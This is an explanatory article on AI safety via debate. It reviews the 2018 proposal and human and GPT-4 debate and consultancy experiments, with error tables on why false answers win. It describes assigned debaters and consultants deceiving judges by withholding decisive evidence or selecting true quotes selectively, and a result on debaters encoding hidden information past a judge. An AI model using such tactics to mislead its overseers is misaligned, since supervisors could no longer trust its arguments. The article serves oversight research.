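# Why a false answer can win a debate against an honest opponent

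## How debate experiments work and what counts as a win for the false answer

AI safety researchers have proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for the supervisor to check alone. Two debaters argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than they do, and the judge picks a winner. The debaters and the judge may be people or language models. Since 2018, several research groups have staged such debates on questions with a known answer, so that they can count how often the judge picks the right one. The judge usually does, but in a minority of debates the judge picks the false answer even though a fully informed opponent argued against it. Those cases matter because the case for debate as a safety method depends on that opponent being able to prevent them.

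### The 2018 proposal and its assumption

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei addressed a limit of training by human approval. A person who cannot do a backflip can still tell a good one from a bad one and reward a robot accordingly. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point them out, but its criticism may also be flawed, and so may the reply to that criticism. They suggested letting two systems continue this exchange as a game until they reach something a person can judge.

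In a debate, two agents see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They take turns making brief statements, then a human judge gives the win to the agent who provided the most true and useful information, and the other agent loses. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears one line of argument rather than a full comparison of the two places, but two strong players chose that line because neither had a better one.

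Counting primes shows why a weak judge might be enough. Suppose Alice claims to know how many primes are below a billion. The judge can check whether a single number is prime, but can't check them all. Alice must also give the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes her count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of these two counts is false too, and Bob points out which. Alice then splits that half again, and after about thirty rounds they are down to one number, which the judge checks. A false total loses, so Alice does best by giving the true one.

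The general version comes from complexity theory. Write *H* for the judge's verdict, with 1 meaning that Alice wins. In a debate of one statement each on a question *q*, Alice can force a win when

$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y) = 1,$$

that is, when she has some statement *x* that survives every reply *y*. Longer debates add further alternations of "there is" and "for all". With perfect play, a judge who can do only a feasible (polynomial) amount of computation can then settle any problem in PSPACE, the class solvable with a feasible amount of memory. Without an opponent, the same judge checking a single system's answers reaches only NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Irving and colleagues were clear that these are analogies.

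The prime example works because Bob can always find the false half and the judge can always check the last step. Arguments in ordinary language don't guarantee either. The proposal therefore depends on an assumption, which it calls the central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." It treats this as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. If the claim holds, the hope is that both agents will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy alone. Later work has qualified the assumption. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), for instance, describes dishonest arguments whose flaw the opponent cannot efficiently locate.

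In the original game, both debaters can defend the same true answer, so researchers who want to test a false one assign the sides. Irving and colleagues did this in a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels. Two programs saw the whole image, committed to different digits and took turns revealing three pixels each, which they could choose but not falsify. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time with debate. In the remaining debates, the false answer won even though every pixel was genuine. Many of these wins passed off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The researchers think this probably happened because the rules allowed only nonzero pixels, so the honest player could not prove its answer by revealing a blank spot where an 8 would have had a stroke.

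### A debate about a story the judge cannot read

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues at New York University ran the game in natural language with human debaters, many from the university's debate team (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023). They took multiple-choice questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, a dataset of reading questions about long texts. The stories average about 27,700 characters, and only the debaters read them. This information gap stands in for the gap in ability between a future AI system and its supervisor, but only roughly, because lacking a text is different from being unable to follow the reasoning.

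The stories are invented, so the answers are hard to guess from general knowledge. In 91% of the debates, the judge's starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%. The team also chose hard questions, keeping those that most readers got wrong with 45 seconds of access to the story and all readers got right with unlimited time. They dropped questions that a sentence or two of context would settle. Each question in the dataset has four options. The debate uses the marked answer, which the dataset records as correct, and the wrong option that readers most often named as the best distractor.

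The judge begins by recording a credence, a probability for each answer. Both debaters then write opening statements simultaneously, so that the dishonest debater has to invent a convincing account before reading the honest one. After that, the judge, the first debater and the second take turns. A speech may run to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verified quotes. The software highlights these to show the judge that they are verbatim, and the rest of the speech is assertion. The judge sees a round's two speeches together, because dishonest debaters often take longer to write and the delay would give them away. On each turn, the judge can ask questions or demand a particular passage, and updates the credences, which the debaters can see. The judge then either stops or accepts a small scoring penalty for another round. Human debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed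 3.5% of the story.

In one published transcript, the false answer would have won if the judge had stopped after the opening statements. The debate was about why Pashkov, a Russian agent in the story *The Cool War*, sold small arms to some Cubans. The answer marked correct was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and the false answer was that he wanted them to make trouble for the Americans. The honest debater opened with a passage in which the arrested Cubans say that "a fat little Russian" framed them. The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans that his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge moved from even odds to 70% for the false answer, complaining that the honest debater had not mentioned the arms, although the quoted passage did mention them. A round later, the judge admitted the mistake and moved to 60% for the correct answer. The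 honest debater then quoted the line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99% for the correct answer.

Michael and colleagues tested what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with a protocol they call consultancy. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half the time, and the judge questions the consultant for as long as seems useful. The consultant gets twice as much space as a debater, 1,500 characters with 500 for quotes, so that the judge can receive as much material per round as in a debate. The researchers meant consultancy to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly, and may learn to sound right without being right. In a human consultancy on the Pashkov question,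 the consultant argued for the distractor, nobody brought up the invoice, and the judge did not reach the marked answer.

### The same game with model debaters

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, worked mainly from University College London. They kept QuALITY and the information gap and changed much of the rest:

- The debaters are language models. In the main experiment GPT-4-Turbo wrote sixteen candidate arguments for each turn, and a model without access to the story picked the most persuasive.
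- Every debate has three rounds, so a judge cannot stop early, and the debaters write simultaneously in all of them.
- A debater gets 150 words per argument and a consultant 300.
- A program compares each quote with the story, ignoring punctuation and capitals, and labels it verified or unverified.
- In the static version the judge reads a finished transcript. In the interactive version the judge can comment between rounds.

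The judges were either language models or people whom the team screened and hired through an annotation platform. Letting the human judges question the debaters did not change their accuracy in debate. This surprised the researchers, because questions should let a judge direct the debaters to whatever is still unclear.

### False wins and how common they are

A false win is a debate in which the judge's final decision favours the answer marked incorrect. When judges give each answer a probability, their decision is the answer they put above 50%, so 55% for the wrong answer counts the same as 99%. Answers are marked correct or incorrect according to the dataset's answer key, which can be mistaken. Michael and colleagues told their judges this and asked them to work out which answer the question writer had marked as correct.

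In New York, judges reached the marked answer in 84% of 154 human debates and 74% of 96 human consultancies, a difference that is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The false answer won about two dozen of those debates, or one in six. In London, human judges reached the marked answer in 88% of model debates and 78% of consultancies, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers. Language-model judges reached it in 76% of debates and 54% of consultancies. So the false answer won about one London debate in eight before human judges and one in four before model judges. The gap between 84% and 88% is hard to interpret because the two teams used different questions, judges and rules.

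Both studies are old by the standards of the field. The New York team collected its data between February and August 2023, and the model debater in its side experiments was a version of GPT-4. The London experiments ran from November 2023 to January 2024, with GPT-4-Turbo as the strongest debater and models such as Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo below it. Newer systems have long superseded all of these models, so the London rates are not estimates for current debaters. The New York debates between humans are less dated. Both studies remain useful because the researchers read the debates their judges got wrong, recorded causes for each, and published sample transcripts.

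### Three meanings of "honest"

In this literature, the honest debater is the one whom the researchers assigned to argue for the answer marked correct. The label does not imply, as it would in ordinary speech, that the debater believes what they argue or says only true things.

A New York debate about a story called *Rx* shows how these meanings can differ. The question asks for the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors. The options are "Blood, Brain" and "Unknown", and the dataset marks "Unknown" as correct. Both are wrong, because the story gives the specialties as medicine and surgery. The debater assigned "Blood, Brain", who was labeled dishonest, began by telling the judge that both options were wrong and quoting the line that proves it. The debater labeled honest replied that the doctors have no specialty and split their tasks equally, which the quoted line contradicts. The judge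 settled on "Unknown" at 60%, and the accuracy figures count the debate as a success.

Debaters are assigned an answer regardless of which one they believe. Human debaters know the story and can form their own view of the question, but it is not obvious what would count as a language model believing an answer. Belief may still affect who wins. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports this effect in its title. If it holds generally, a model that is assigned the answer marked correct but leans towards the other one starts at a disadvantage, and some false answers would win because the model was mistaken about the question before the debate began.

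Honest debaters sometimes say false things because they misread the story, and at least one in New York lied on purpose. Dishonest debaters can make much of their case with true statements. The line about disturbances near the United States, for example, really is in *The Cool War*. A verified quote is certain to be in the text, but the judge can't see from it what comes a page later. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) formally analyzes the freedom a debater still has when every statement is accurate and the verdict is correct, which is to choose which true claims to present, how to frame them and in what order. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater uses that choice to convey information about a matter the judge was never asked to decide, with little or no reduction in its chance of winning. That result concerns the side effects of debates that reach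 the right verdict, but the 2018 digit experiment had already shown that the same freedom can lead to wrong verdicts, even when the liar could reveal only real pixels.

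## How researchers classified the debates that the false answer won

The New York and London teams both reviewed the verdicts that their human judges got wrong and tagged each one with one or more causes, such as the judge overlooking an argument or the honest debater leaving out an important passage. In both studies, the most common tag for debates was the honest debater's poor use of evidence from the story. How far to trust that result depends on how many debates it is based on and how the researchers assigned the tags.

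### The New York tags

Michael and colleagues tagged only the sessions in which people argued, not those in which GPT-4 did. The percentages in the table are theirs, and each is a share of the wrong verdicts under that protocol. The counts in brackets are inferred from the published figures. "Clash" means engaging directly with the opponent's claims.

| Group | Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|
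| Question | False presupposition, or the marked answer is plainly wrong | 13% (3) | 4% (1) |
| Question | Hinges on slight differences in meaning | 8% (2) | 0% |
| Question | Correct answer requires large inferences or guesses beyond the text | 4% (1) | 8% (2) |
| Judge | Misses a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% (9) | 20% (5) |
| Judge | Follows a false intuition that the dishonest debater plays to | 29% (7) | 24% (6) |
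| Judge | Stops after one round | 25% (6) | 8% (2) |
| Judge | Misreads or misinterprets the question | 17% (4) | 4% (1) |
| Judge | Decides on superficial behaviour | 13% (3) | 8% (2) |
| Judge | Changes sides and stops at once | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
| Judge | Gives in to rhetoric and style | 8% (2) | 8% (2) |
| Judge | Cannot get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% (13) |
| Honest debater | Does not present important evidence when needed | 46% (11) | 20% (5) |
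| Honest debater | Lack of clash | 21% (5) | 0% |
| Honest debater | Says something false and gets caught | 8% (2) | 4% (1) |
| Honest debater | Debate is hard to follow, even for an attentive judge | 4% (1) | 4% (1) |

The counts can be worked out from the reported percentages. An accuracy of 84% in 154 debates leaves 24 or 25 wrong verdicts. Only 24 fits the table, because three out of 24 is 12.5%, which rounds to the listed 13%, and no whole number out of 25 does. So "46%" means 11 debates and "4%" means one. An accuracy of 74% in 96 consultancies leaves 25 wrong verdicts, which fits that column because every entry is a multiple of 4%.

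With so few cases, the percentages are imprecise. For a share $\hat p$ observed in $n$ independent cases, the Wilson formula gives the 95% interval

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96.$$

For a cause that appears in 11 of the 24 debates, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 65%. For a cause that appears in one debate, it runs from about 1% to 20%. The order of the causes is just as uncertain. Poor use of evidence appears in two more debates than judge inattentiveness, so reading two transcripts slightly differently could have produced a tie.

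A debate could also have more than one tag. The debate column adds up to 58 tags on 24 debates, an average of 2.4 each. Of these tags, 33 concern the judge, 19 the honest debater and six the question. The paper's abstract attributes 46% of the debate errors to mistakes by the honest debater, but those debates may also have a judge tag. The table gives only a total for each tag, so it doesn't show how many do. Between 11 and 19 of the 24 debates involved some failing by the honest debater, and between nine and 24 involved one by the judge, so the table doesn't show which of the two failed in more debates.

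### The London tags

Khan and colleagues had more errors to work with. In their final test, human judges got 161 of 953 judgments wrong. The error rate was 22% in consultancies and 12% in debates. Their table again gives percentages of the wrong judgments under each protocol, with the static and interactive versions combined.

| Group | Cause | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Correct answer is difficult to demonstrate with quotes | 26% | 5% |
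| Question | Correct answer requires large inferences or guesses beyond the text | 14% | 4% |
| Judge | Misreads the debate or misses key evidence | 25% | 11% |
| Judge | Follows a wrong intuition or prior belief | 5% | 3% |
| Judge | Selects the wrong answer by accident | 4% | 3% |
| Judge | Makes an invalid leap of logic | 2% | 4% |
| Judge | Cannot get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 74% |
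| Judge | Trusts a dishonest consultant who has no plausible evidence | – | 14% |
| Honest debater | Chooses quotes poorly | 67% | 13% |
| Honest debater | Lack of clash | 26% | – |
| Honest debater | Debate is hard to follow, even for an attentive judge | 9% | 1% |
| Honest debater | Does not address the judge's questions | 5% | 3% |
| Honest debater | Uses unverified quotes | 0% | 3% |

The paper does not state how the 161 errors divide between the protocols. A split of 57 in debates and 104 in consultancies matches both error rates and every percentage in the table, so 67% is probably 38 judgments. That is stronger evidence than 11 debates, but weaker than the count suggests, because the 21 judges all worked through the same 47 questions. Each question received between four and eight judgments under each protocol, so a question with no good quote available, or one badly argued transcript,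 could produce several wrong judgments with the same tag. The Wilson interval for 38 out of 57 is 54% to 78%, but it assumes independent cases, so it is probably too narrow.

In the New York study, 57% of the debate tags concern the judge and 33% the honest debater, compared with about 20% and 58% in the London study. Some of the difference comes from the rules, because London's judges could not end a debate early. But leaving out New York's two tags for stopping too soon still leaves the judge's share there at half. The London team had also trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with one another and gave the best explanations. Its honest debaters were language models, which often repeated a quote from an earlier round when the story contained another quote that would have settled the question.

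The London table has no tag for defective questions, probably because the team had removed most of them in advance. The team used only questions that every reader with unlimited time had called unambiguous, and checked the pairs of answers by hand. The London table does have a tag for answers that are hard to demonstrate with quotes, which the New York table lacks. A New York tagger might have blamed the honest debater in such a case. Because the two lists of tags differ, a gap of a few points between similar rows means little.

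### What changes when there is no opponent

In most consultancy errors, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This happened in 52% of the New York cases and 74% of the London ones. According to Khan and colleagues, the consultant usually quoted passages that made the false answer plausible and avoided the ones that would disprove it. The judge asked for contrary evidence and often got none. An honest consultant may also have none to show, so the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding something. Dishonest human consultants in New York deceived their judges 40% of the time.

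A debate has a second person who knows the story and wants the judge to see the missing passage. If that person doesn't quote it, the researchers record an error by the honest debater. The most frequent tags under the two protocols therefore describe similar situations, in which an important passage did not reach the judge when it was needed. To see how much the opponent helps, it is better to count errors per 100 sessions than to compare shares of the errors. These rates follow from the published figures and the inferred counts:

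| Per 100 sessions | New York debates | New York consultancies | London debates | London consultancies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong judgments | 16 | 26 | 12 | 22 |
| Dishonest consultant withholds key evidence | – | 14 | – | 16 |
| Honest side uses evidence poorly | 7 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| Judge is inattentive | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In both cities, evidence problems affected about 19 in 100 consultancies but only seven or eight in 100 debates. Judges were inattentive about equally often under both protocols. Inattention accounts for a larger share of errors in debate than in consultancy (38% against 20% in New York), mainly because debate has fewer errors overall. An opponent therefore appears to remove many of the errors caused by hidden evidence, but few of those caused by judges missing what is already on the page.

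*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a comparison that used model judges and did not rely on tags. The tasks were programming problems and visual logic puzzles that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution and argued for it, and in the debate version a critic could agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of a stronger debater with a weaker judge, the critic reduced the rate at which judges endorsed wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and hardly changed the rate at which they rejected correct ones. In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. The critic in those pairings was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them.

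Quoting mattered in the New York and London tables partly because the judges could not read the story. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports on 24 debates that involved no hidden text and that a model judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. Twelve came from ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic problems, and the judge made errors of logic in 11 of them. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. In six of these, the dishonest debater interpreted an ambiguous question in a way that suited the false answer. Weak arguing by the honest debater explained only three of the 24 failures. The researchers took equal numbers from the two datasets, so the combined totals do not estimate how often each cause occurs in general. The results do show that the 46% and 67% figures cannot be applied to debates about logic or general knowledge.

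### Who assigned the tags, and what they could know

According to the contribution list in the New York paper, Petty, Mahdi, Michael and Rein did the error analysis. All four had also debated and judged in the experiment, so they may have tagged some debates they had taken part in. Khan and colleagues say they read the transcripts, the judges' explanations and the relevant parts of the stories, but they don't say which of them did this. Neither error analysis reports how often two people working separately chose the same tags.

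That omission matters because many of the tags call for judgment. It is easy to check whether a judge stopped after one round, but readers may disagree about whether an argument was "clear" enough that missing it counts as inattentiveness. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) describes a more careful procedure for a related task. Two researchers independently coded participants' free-text responses, compared their codes and then met to resolve the differences. Agreement on two of the categories was 84% and 88% after the meeting, so these figures don't measure how often the researchers agreed beforehand.

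The taggers also knew the right answer. The researchers' analysis drew on forms in which the New York participants explained why they had won or lost, or judged rightly or wrongly, but the participants filled these in after seeing which answer was marked correct. Someone who knows the right answer can easily find the passage that should have settled the debate, but that passage may have looked less decisive to a debater choosing among dozens under a character limit. London's judges received no feedback during the final test, so hindsight is less of a problem in their explanations. In a few of those explanations, the judge argued for one answer and then selected the other by mistake.

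Both teams also tagged only the wrong verdicts, so it is impossible to tell whether a failing makes a false win more likely or is common in all debates. In the debate about Pashkov and the Cubans, for example, the judge was inattentive and the honest debater was late with the decisive quote. Neither failing appears in the table because the judge still reached the correct answer.

Even when a failing contributed to a false win, correcting something else might have been enough to prevent it. The London results suggest this. When Khan and colleagues combined several judges' answers to the same question, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debate rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. More than half of the wrong judgments must therefore have come on questions that the judges got right as a group. Poor quotes may have misled one judge while others still answered the same question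 correctly. The researchers leave open whether combining the answers mainly cancels out the judges' mistakes or the differences in how well the honest debaters argued.

Neither table has a tag for mistakes by the dishonest debater. Such mistakes help the judge reach the correct verdict, and the teams did not tag correct verdicts. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their high accuracy may be partly due to dishonest debaters who missed a winning strategy or gave up too easily. Checking this from the transcripts would require inventing a better false argument, then guessing whether the judge would have believed it and whether the honest debater could have answered it. This also limits what we can learn from the tables about more skilled debaters. A tagger can point to the quote that might have rescued one of the 24 lost debates, but nobody knows how many of the other 130 a more skilled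 dishonest debater would have won.

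## Honest debaters who leave the decisive evidence unquoted

The researchers blamed the honest debater's use of evidence in 11 of the 24 debates that the false answer won in New York, and in roughly 38 of the 57 wrong debate judgments in London. Khan and colleagues found that the honest debater often failed to quote a line from the story that clearly supported the marked answer or disproved one of the opponent's claims.

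These mistakes hurt the honest debater because the judge can't read the story and has only the small selection of text that each debater quotes. Suppose the honest debater quotes a passage that fits both answers about equally well, and the dishonest debater quotes a vivid line that fits the false one. The quoted evidence then supports the false answer better, so even a judge who reasons well from it can reach the wrong conclusion.

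Judges rely heavily on quotes. When Khan and colleagues surveyed their judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said they mostly went by the quotes. In a separate test, with GPT-4-Turbo as both debater and judge, the team removed either the quotes or the arguments. Accuracy fell when the debaters could only argue, which the team attributes to the dishonest debater being able to lie more easily. It rose well above the normal level when they could only quote. So on average the quotes favoured the true answer, and the debaters' own arguments reduced that advantage.

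A missing quote is not always the debater's fault. In 26% of the wrong debate judgments in London, the researchers noted that the marked answer was difficult to demonstrate with quotes. A story can imply a motive without stating it, which leaves even a perfect debater with no line to quote. Some of these judgments may be among the 38 with poorly chosen quotes, so it is unclear how many of the 38 a better debater could have prevented.

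### One question in four settings

Michael and colleagues published four transcripts about why Pashkov sold small arms to the Cubans: a debate and a consultancy with human experts, and one of each with GPT-4. The researchers chose these transcripts because they were interesting, so the four illustrate how evidence gets lost but can't show how often.

The marked answer, that Pashkov wanted scapegoats, depends on an invoice that he slips into his pocket from the Cubans' table while selling to them. He later drops it on the front seat of a stolen car. A captain then reports that someone has found it there and that two Cuban agents are under arrest. The false answer, that he wanted trouble for the Americans, depends on a single remark to his customers: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

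| Setting | Rounds | Judge's credence in the marked answer | What the judge saw of the planted invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 3 | 50% → 99% | Verified quotes of Pashkov planting it and of its discovery |
| Human consultancy, for the false answer | 11 | 50% → 40% | Nothing |
| GPT-4 debate | 7 | 60% → 65% | A verified quote of its discovery; the planting only asserted |
| GPT-4 consultancy, for the marked answer | 3 | 50% → 99% | Nothing |

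In the human debate, the judge's credences give a rough measure of what each round contributed. If a round moves the judge's credence in the marked answer from $p_0$ to $p_1$, it multiplies the odds on that answer by

$$K=\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}.$$

The judge's credence went from 50% to 30%, then to 60% and finally to 99%, so $K$ was about 0.43 in the first round, 3.5 in the second and 66 in the third, when the honest debater quoted the invoice. People state probabilities imprecisely near the extremes, and a final credence of 95% would have made the last $K$ about 13. Either way, the invoice changed the judge's odds far more than either earlier round did.

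The honest debater quoted the decisive evidence only after the judge complained that it was unclear how buying arms had led to the Cubans' arrest or how anyone had framed them. The judge had also asked the dishonest debater twice for the full passage about the sale. The dishonest debater eventually quoted part of it, including the sentence in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, which completed the honest debater's case. The judge explained the verdict by saying that the honest debater's evidence came later in the story and that the dishonest debater had not contested it.

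The second reason matters because the invoice is less conclusive than 99% suggests. It proves that Pashkov framed the Cubans, but not strictly that he sold them arms in order to do so. He could also have wanted a disturbance near the United States. GPT-4 made this reply when it played the dishonest debater, but the human in that role never did.

In the human consultancy, the consultant argued for the false answer and had no opponent to quote the invoice. The judge was suspicious and worked hard. After four speeches built around the remark about disturbances, the judge asked what a dishonest debater would quote in favour of the other answer. The consultant mentioned the arrest, said it would take some spinning to make anything of it, and quoted the captain's report up to the words "and a cache". In roughly the next eighty words of the story, the Cubans complain that a Russian has framed them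 and the captain mentions the invoice. The consultant said the quote space had run out and offered to continue in the next speech, but did not. The judge moved to 70% for the false answer.

The judge then asked for a complete plot summary. The summary left out the arrest, and the verified excerpt from the hospital scene began about thirty words after the sentence in which Pashkov plants the invoice. The consultant had included the line about Pashkov pocketing the invoice in an earlier speech, but only in unverified text and without the later passages that explain its significance. The judge next asked for the story's opening and closing passages, which didn't help. After eleven speeches, the judge chose the false answer with 60% confidence and said the consultant might be hiding evidence.

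It's unclear from the transcript whether the consultant was hiding the invoice or had missed its importance, though the consultant did call the story confusing more than once. Either way, the judge was unlikely to find the invoice by questioning, because a judge who hasn't read the story doesn't know there is an invoice to ask about. An honest debater who doesn't quote it wastes the advantage of having read the story.

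In the GPT-4 debate, the honest debater nearly wasted the decisive sentence. Its opening speech stated the key fact, that Pashkov leaves an invoice in a stolen car to frame the Cubans, but didn't quote the sentence. Instead it quoted the remark about disturbances, which was the best line for the other side, and argued that this could also be part of a scapegoating plan. Its opponent quoted the same remark, and the two debaters used it in 12 of their 14 speeches.

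In the fourth round, both debaters quoted the captain's report of the invoice. That line shows that the invoice was in the car but not who put it there, and neither debater ever quoted the sentence that shows who did. The dishonest debater agreed that Pashkov had planted it and argued that the framing simply added to the chaos he wanted near America. The judge asked for evidence, for summaries with quotes, and for each debater to answer the other's interpretation, then gave up, saying the debate had become circular. Over seven rounds, the judge's confidence in the answer marked correct rose from 60% to 65%, which multiplied the odds by only about 1.2, but the debate still counts as a success in the accuracy figures.

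The GPT-4 consultancy also counts as one, though the consultant quoted even less of the relevant evidence. It argued for the marked answer and quoted Pashkov's order to keep the Cubans in town, then quoted passages about a different scheme, in which he impersonates an American colonel to get a writer out of Russia. These passages show that Pashkov is devious, but not why he sold the arms. The judge's confidence in the marked answer went from 50% to 99% after the third speech. A consultant defending the false answer could have quoted the same passages about the impersonation, so the judge reached the right answer with little evidence for it.

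### How much debaters quote and how often they repeat themselves

GPT-4's behavior in the Pashkov debate was typical. Michael and colleagues measured how much new material from the story the judge saw in each kind of session. The debate columns combine the totals for both debaters.

| | Human debate | Human consultancy | GPT-4 debate | GPT-4 consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly quoted characters per round (limit 500) | 362 | 402 | 127 | 169 |
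| All characters per round (limit 1,500) | 1,319 | 1,004 | 1,188 | 926 |
| Share of quoted material that repeats earlier quotes | 3% | 2% | 35% | 26% |
| Judge accuracy | 84% | 74% | 78% | 80% |

The GPT-4 debaters wrote 90% as much text per round as the human debaters but quoted only about a third as much new evidence, even though they were instructed twice not to reuse a quote. A round of human debate gave judges 0.09 bits of information on average, and a round of GPT-4 debate gave them 0.00, where one bit takes a judge from 50% confidence in the marked answer to certainty.

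An honest debater would not necessarily win by quoting more. Human consultants quoted more per round than human debaters did, and their sessions lasted longer. They revealed 5.8% of the story on average, compared with 3.5% in debates, but their judges were still wrong more often. A dishonest consultant can fill the allowance with genuine quotes that avoid the point, as the one in the Pashkov session did. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quote so much because the judge has no reason to trust their claims, whereas a claim in a debate gains some credibility if a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

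The GPT-4 debates also did better than their evidence would suggest, with an accuracy of 78%, not significantly different from the 84% for human debates. This is probably because GPT-4 was bad at defending false answers too. When it acted as a dishonest consultant, judges saw through it 87% of the time, far more often than they saw through dishonest humans. An honest debater can win with poor quotes if the opponent is unconvincing, so the GPT-4 figures are a poor guide to how much bad evidence would hurt an honest debater against a skilled liar.

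### Claims and questions left unanswered

The judge in the human debate about Pashkov took the dishonest debater's silence as a sign that the invoice evidence was sound. That inference is sensible, since an opponent who knows the story should object to anything false. But it can also lead a judge to believe a false claim that an honest debater ignores. The New York team tagged five of its 24 lost debates for lack of clash, and the London team tagged about 15 of its 57 wrong judgments for the same reason.

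Lack of clash overlaps with poor use of evidence. In a debate about a hidden story, the most convincing reply to a false claim is often the line that disproves it, so a debater who doesn't quote that line may get both tags. Either failing can also occur alone. A debater can quote excellent evidence for the marked answer but leave the judge wondering about a point on the other side, or reply to everything without quoting anything new, as the GPT-4 debaters did towards the end of the Pashkov debate.

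The New York judges rated debaters from 1 to 5 for clash and for the quality of their evidence. GPT-4 averaged 1.6 for clash and 2.2 for evidence, while the human debaters averaged 2.5 for both. The wider gap in clash is a little surprising, given how much less GPT-4 quoted. The human averages were also below the middle of the scale, although most of the humans were experienced competitive debaters.

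The format can make it harder for debaters to engage with each other's arguments. Because London's debaters wrote simultaneously, neither could answer the other until the second round. Khan and colleagues found that their models often spent the later rounds repeating or extending their own case unless the prompt specified a purpose for each round, first an opening statement, then a critique of the opponent, then a rebuttal.

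A debater can ignore the judge as well as the opponent. The London team tagged 5% of its wrong debate judgments, about three, as cases where the honest debater had not dealt with the judge's questions. Only judges in interactive debates could ask questions, so the rate among those debates must have been higher. The New York table has no such tag, but the judges there often told the researchers that they struggled to get new quotes from GPT-4. In the Pashkov debate, the judge told both debaters to use up their quote allowance, but each replied with the same two lines as before.

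*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), offers a way to separate the effect of rebuttal from the effect of evidence. The researchers used the same collection of stories to compare debate with double consultancy, in which the judge reads two consultants side by side, one for each answer, and neither consultant sees what the other has written. The judge therefore gets evidence for both answers but no rebuttals. Double consultancy closed most of the accuracy gap between ordinary consultancy and debate.

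For those debaters, then, most of the benefit of debate came from showing the judge both sides' evidence, and replying to each other added much less. This fits the London table, where the researchers tagged poor quotes more than twice as often as lack of clash. But these debaters were small models, built on an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and may have been poor at rebuttal. Better debaters might benefit more from replying to each other.

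### Evidence choice by stronger debaters

Khan and colleagues ran a tournament among 20 versions of four language models and examined the quotes of some of them. The more persuasive debaters used longer quotes and more verified ones, repeated themselves less, and invented fewer of their quotes. A program can count these differences, but they don't measure whether a debater found the right line. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the tournament, made the poor quote choices that the team recorded in its error table.

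Part of the problem may be how the team picked the arguments. A model chose the most persuasive of sixteen candidates for each turn, but it couldn't read the story, and it saw only a stock claim that the opponent was wrong in place of the opponent's speech for that round. In one published example, it gave two candidates for the same side probabilities of 99.98% and 95.4%. The model could compare how persuasive the candidates sounded, but it couldn't detect that they had left out a stronger quote from the story. If none of the sixteen contained that quote, the method couldn't add it.

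The team also tried to fix this weakness by adding a critic model with access to the story. The critic pointed out faults in the draft argument, including repeated quotes and useful ones the debater had overlooked, and the debater then revised the draft. Debaters were more persuasive with this help than without any, but less persuasive than when the best of many drafts was chosen. The researchers infer that writing a useful critique is harder than recognizing a good argument.

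When the team extended debates between GPT-4-Turbo debaters to as many as six rounds, the accuracy of model judges did not improve. It was highest after one or two rounds. The researchers suspect this was partly because the honest debaters were poor at recalling the best quotes. An extra round gives a debater another chance to find a decisive passage it has missed, but it helps little if the debater goes back to the quotes it already knows.

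Training doesn't necessarily fix this problem either. Arnesen and colleagues trained their debaters to win, and judge accuracy rose by four percentage points. Yet the example transcript they print, between two copies of the fully trained model, is full of quotes that don't support the claims attached to them. One debater argues that a family is travelling together because they are missionaries, and the other that they want to make money. The first quotes a woman who looks forward to having as many babies as she likes. The second quotes a grandfather's boast about a fortune he has already made, and later offers his complaint about an unreliable model of vehicle as proof of a commercial motive. In its second speech, the first debater repeats the fragment "It's not big, but" dozens of times.

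Later experiments have used much stronger debaters but have not always tested this skill. The prompt in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tells debaters to prioritize the reference sources with the strongest evidence for their side and warns that they will lose credit for misrepresenting evidence. This advice is sensible but hard to follow. The London prompt had already told its debaters that repeating quotes gave no advantage, and they repeated them anyway.

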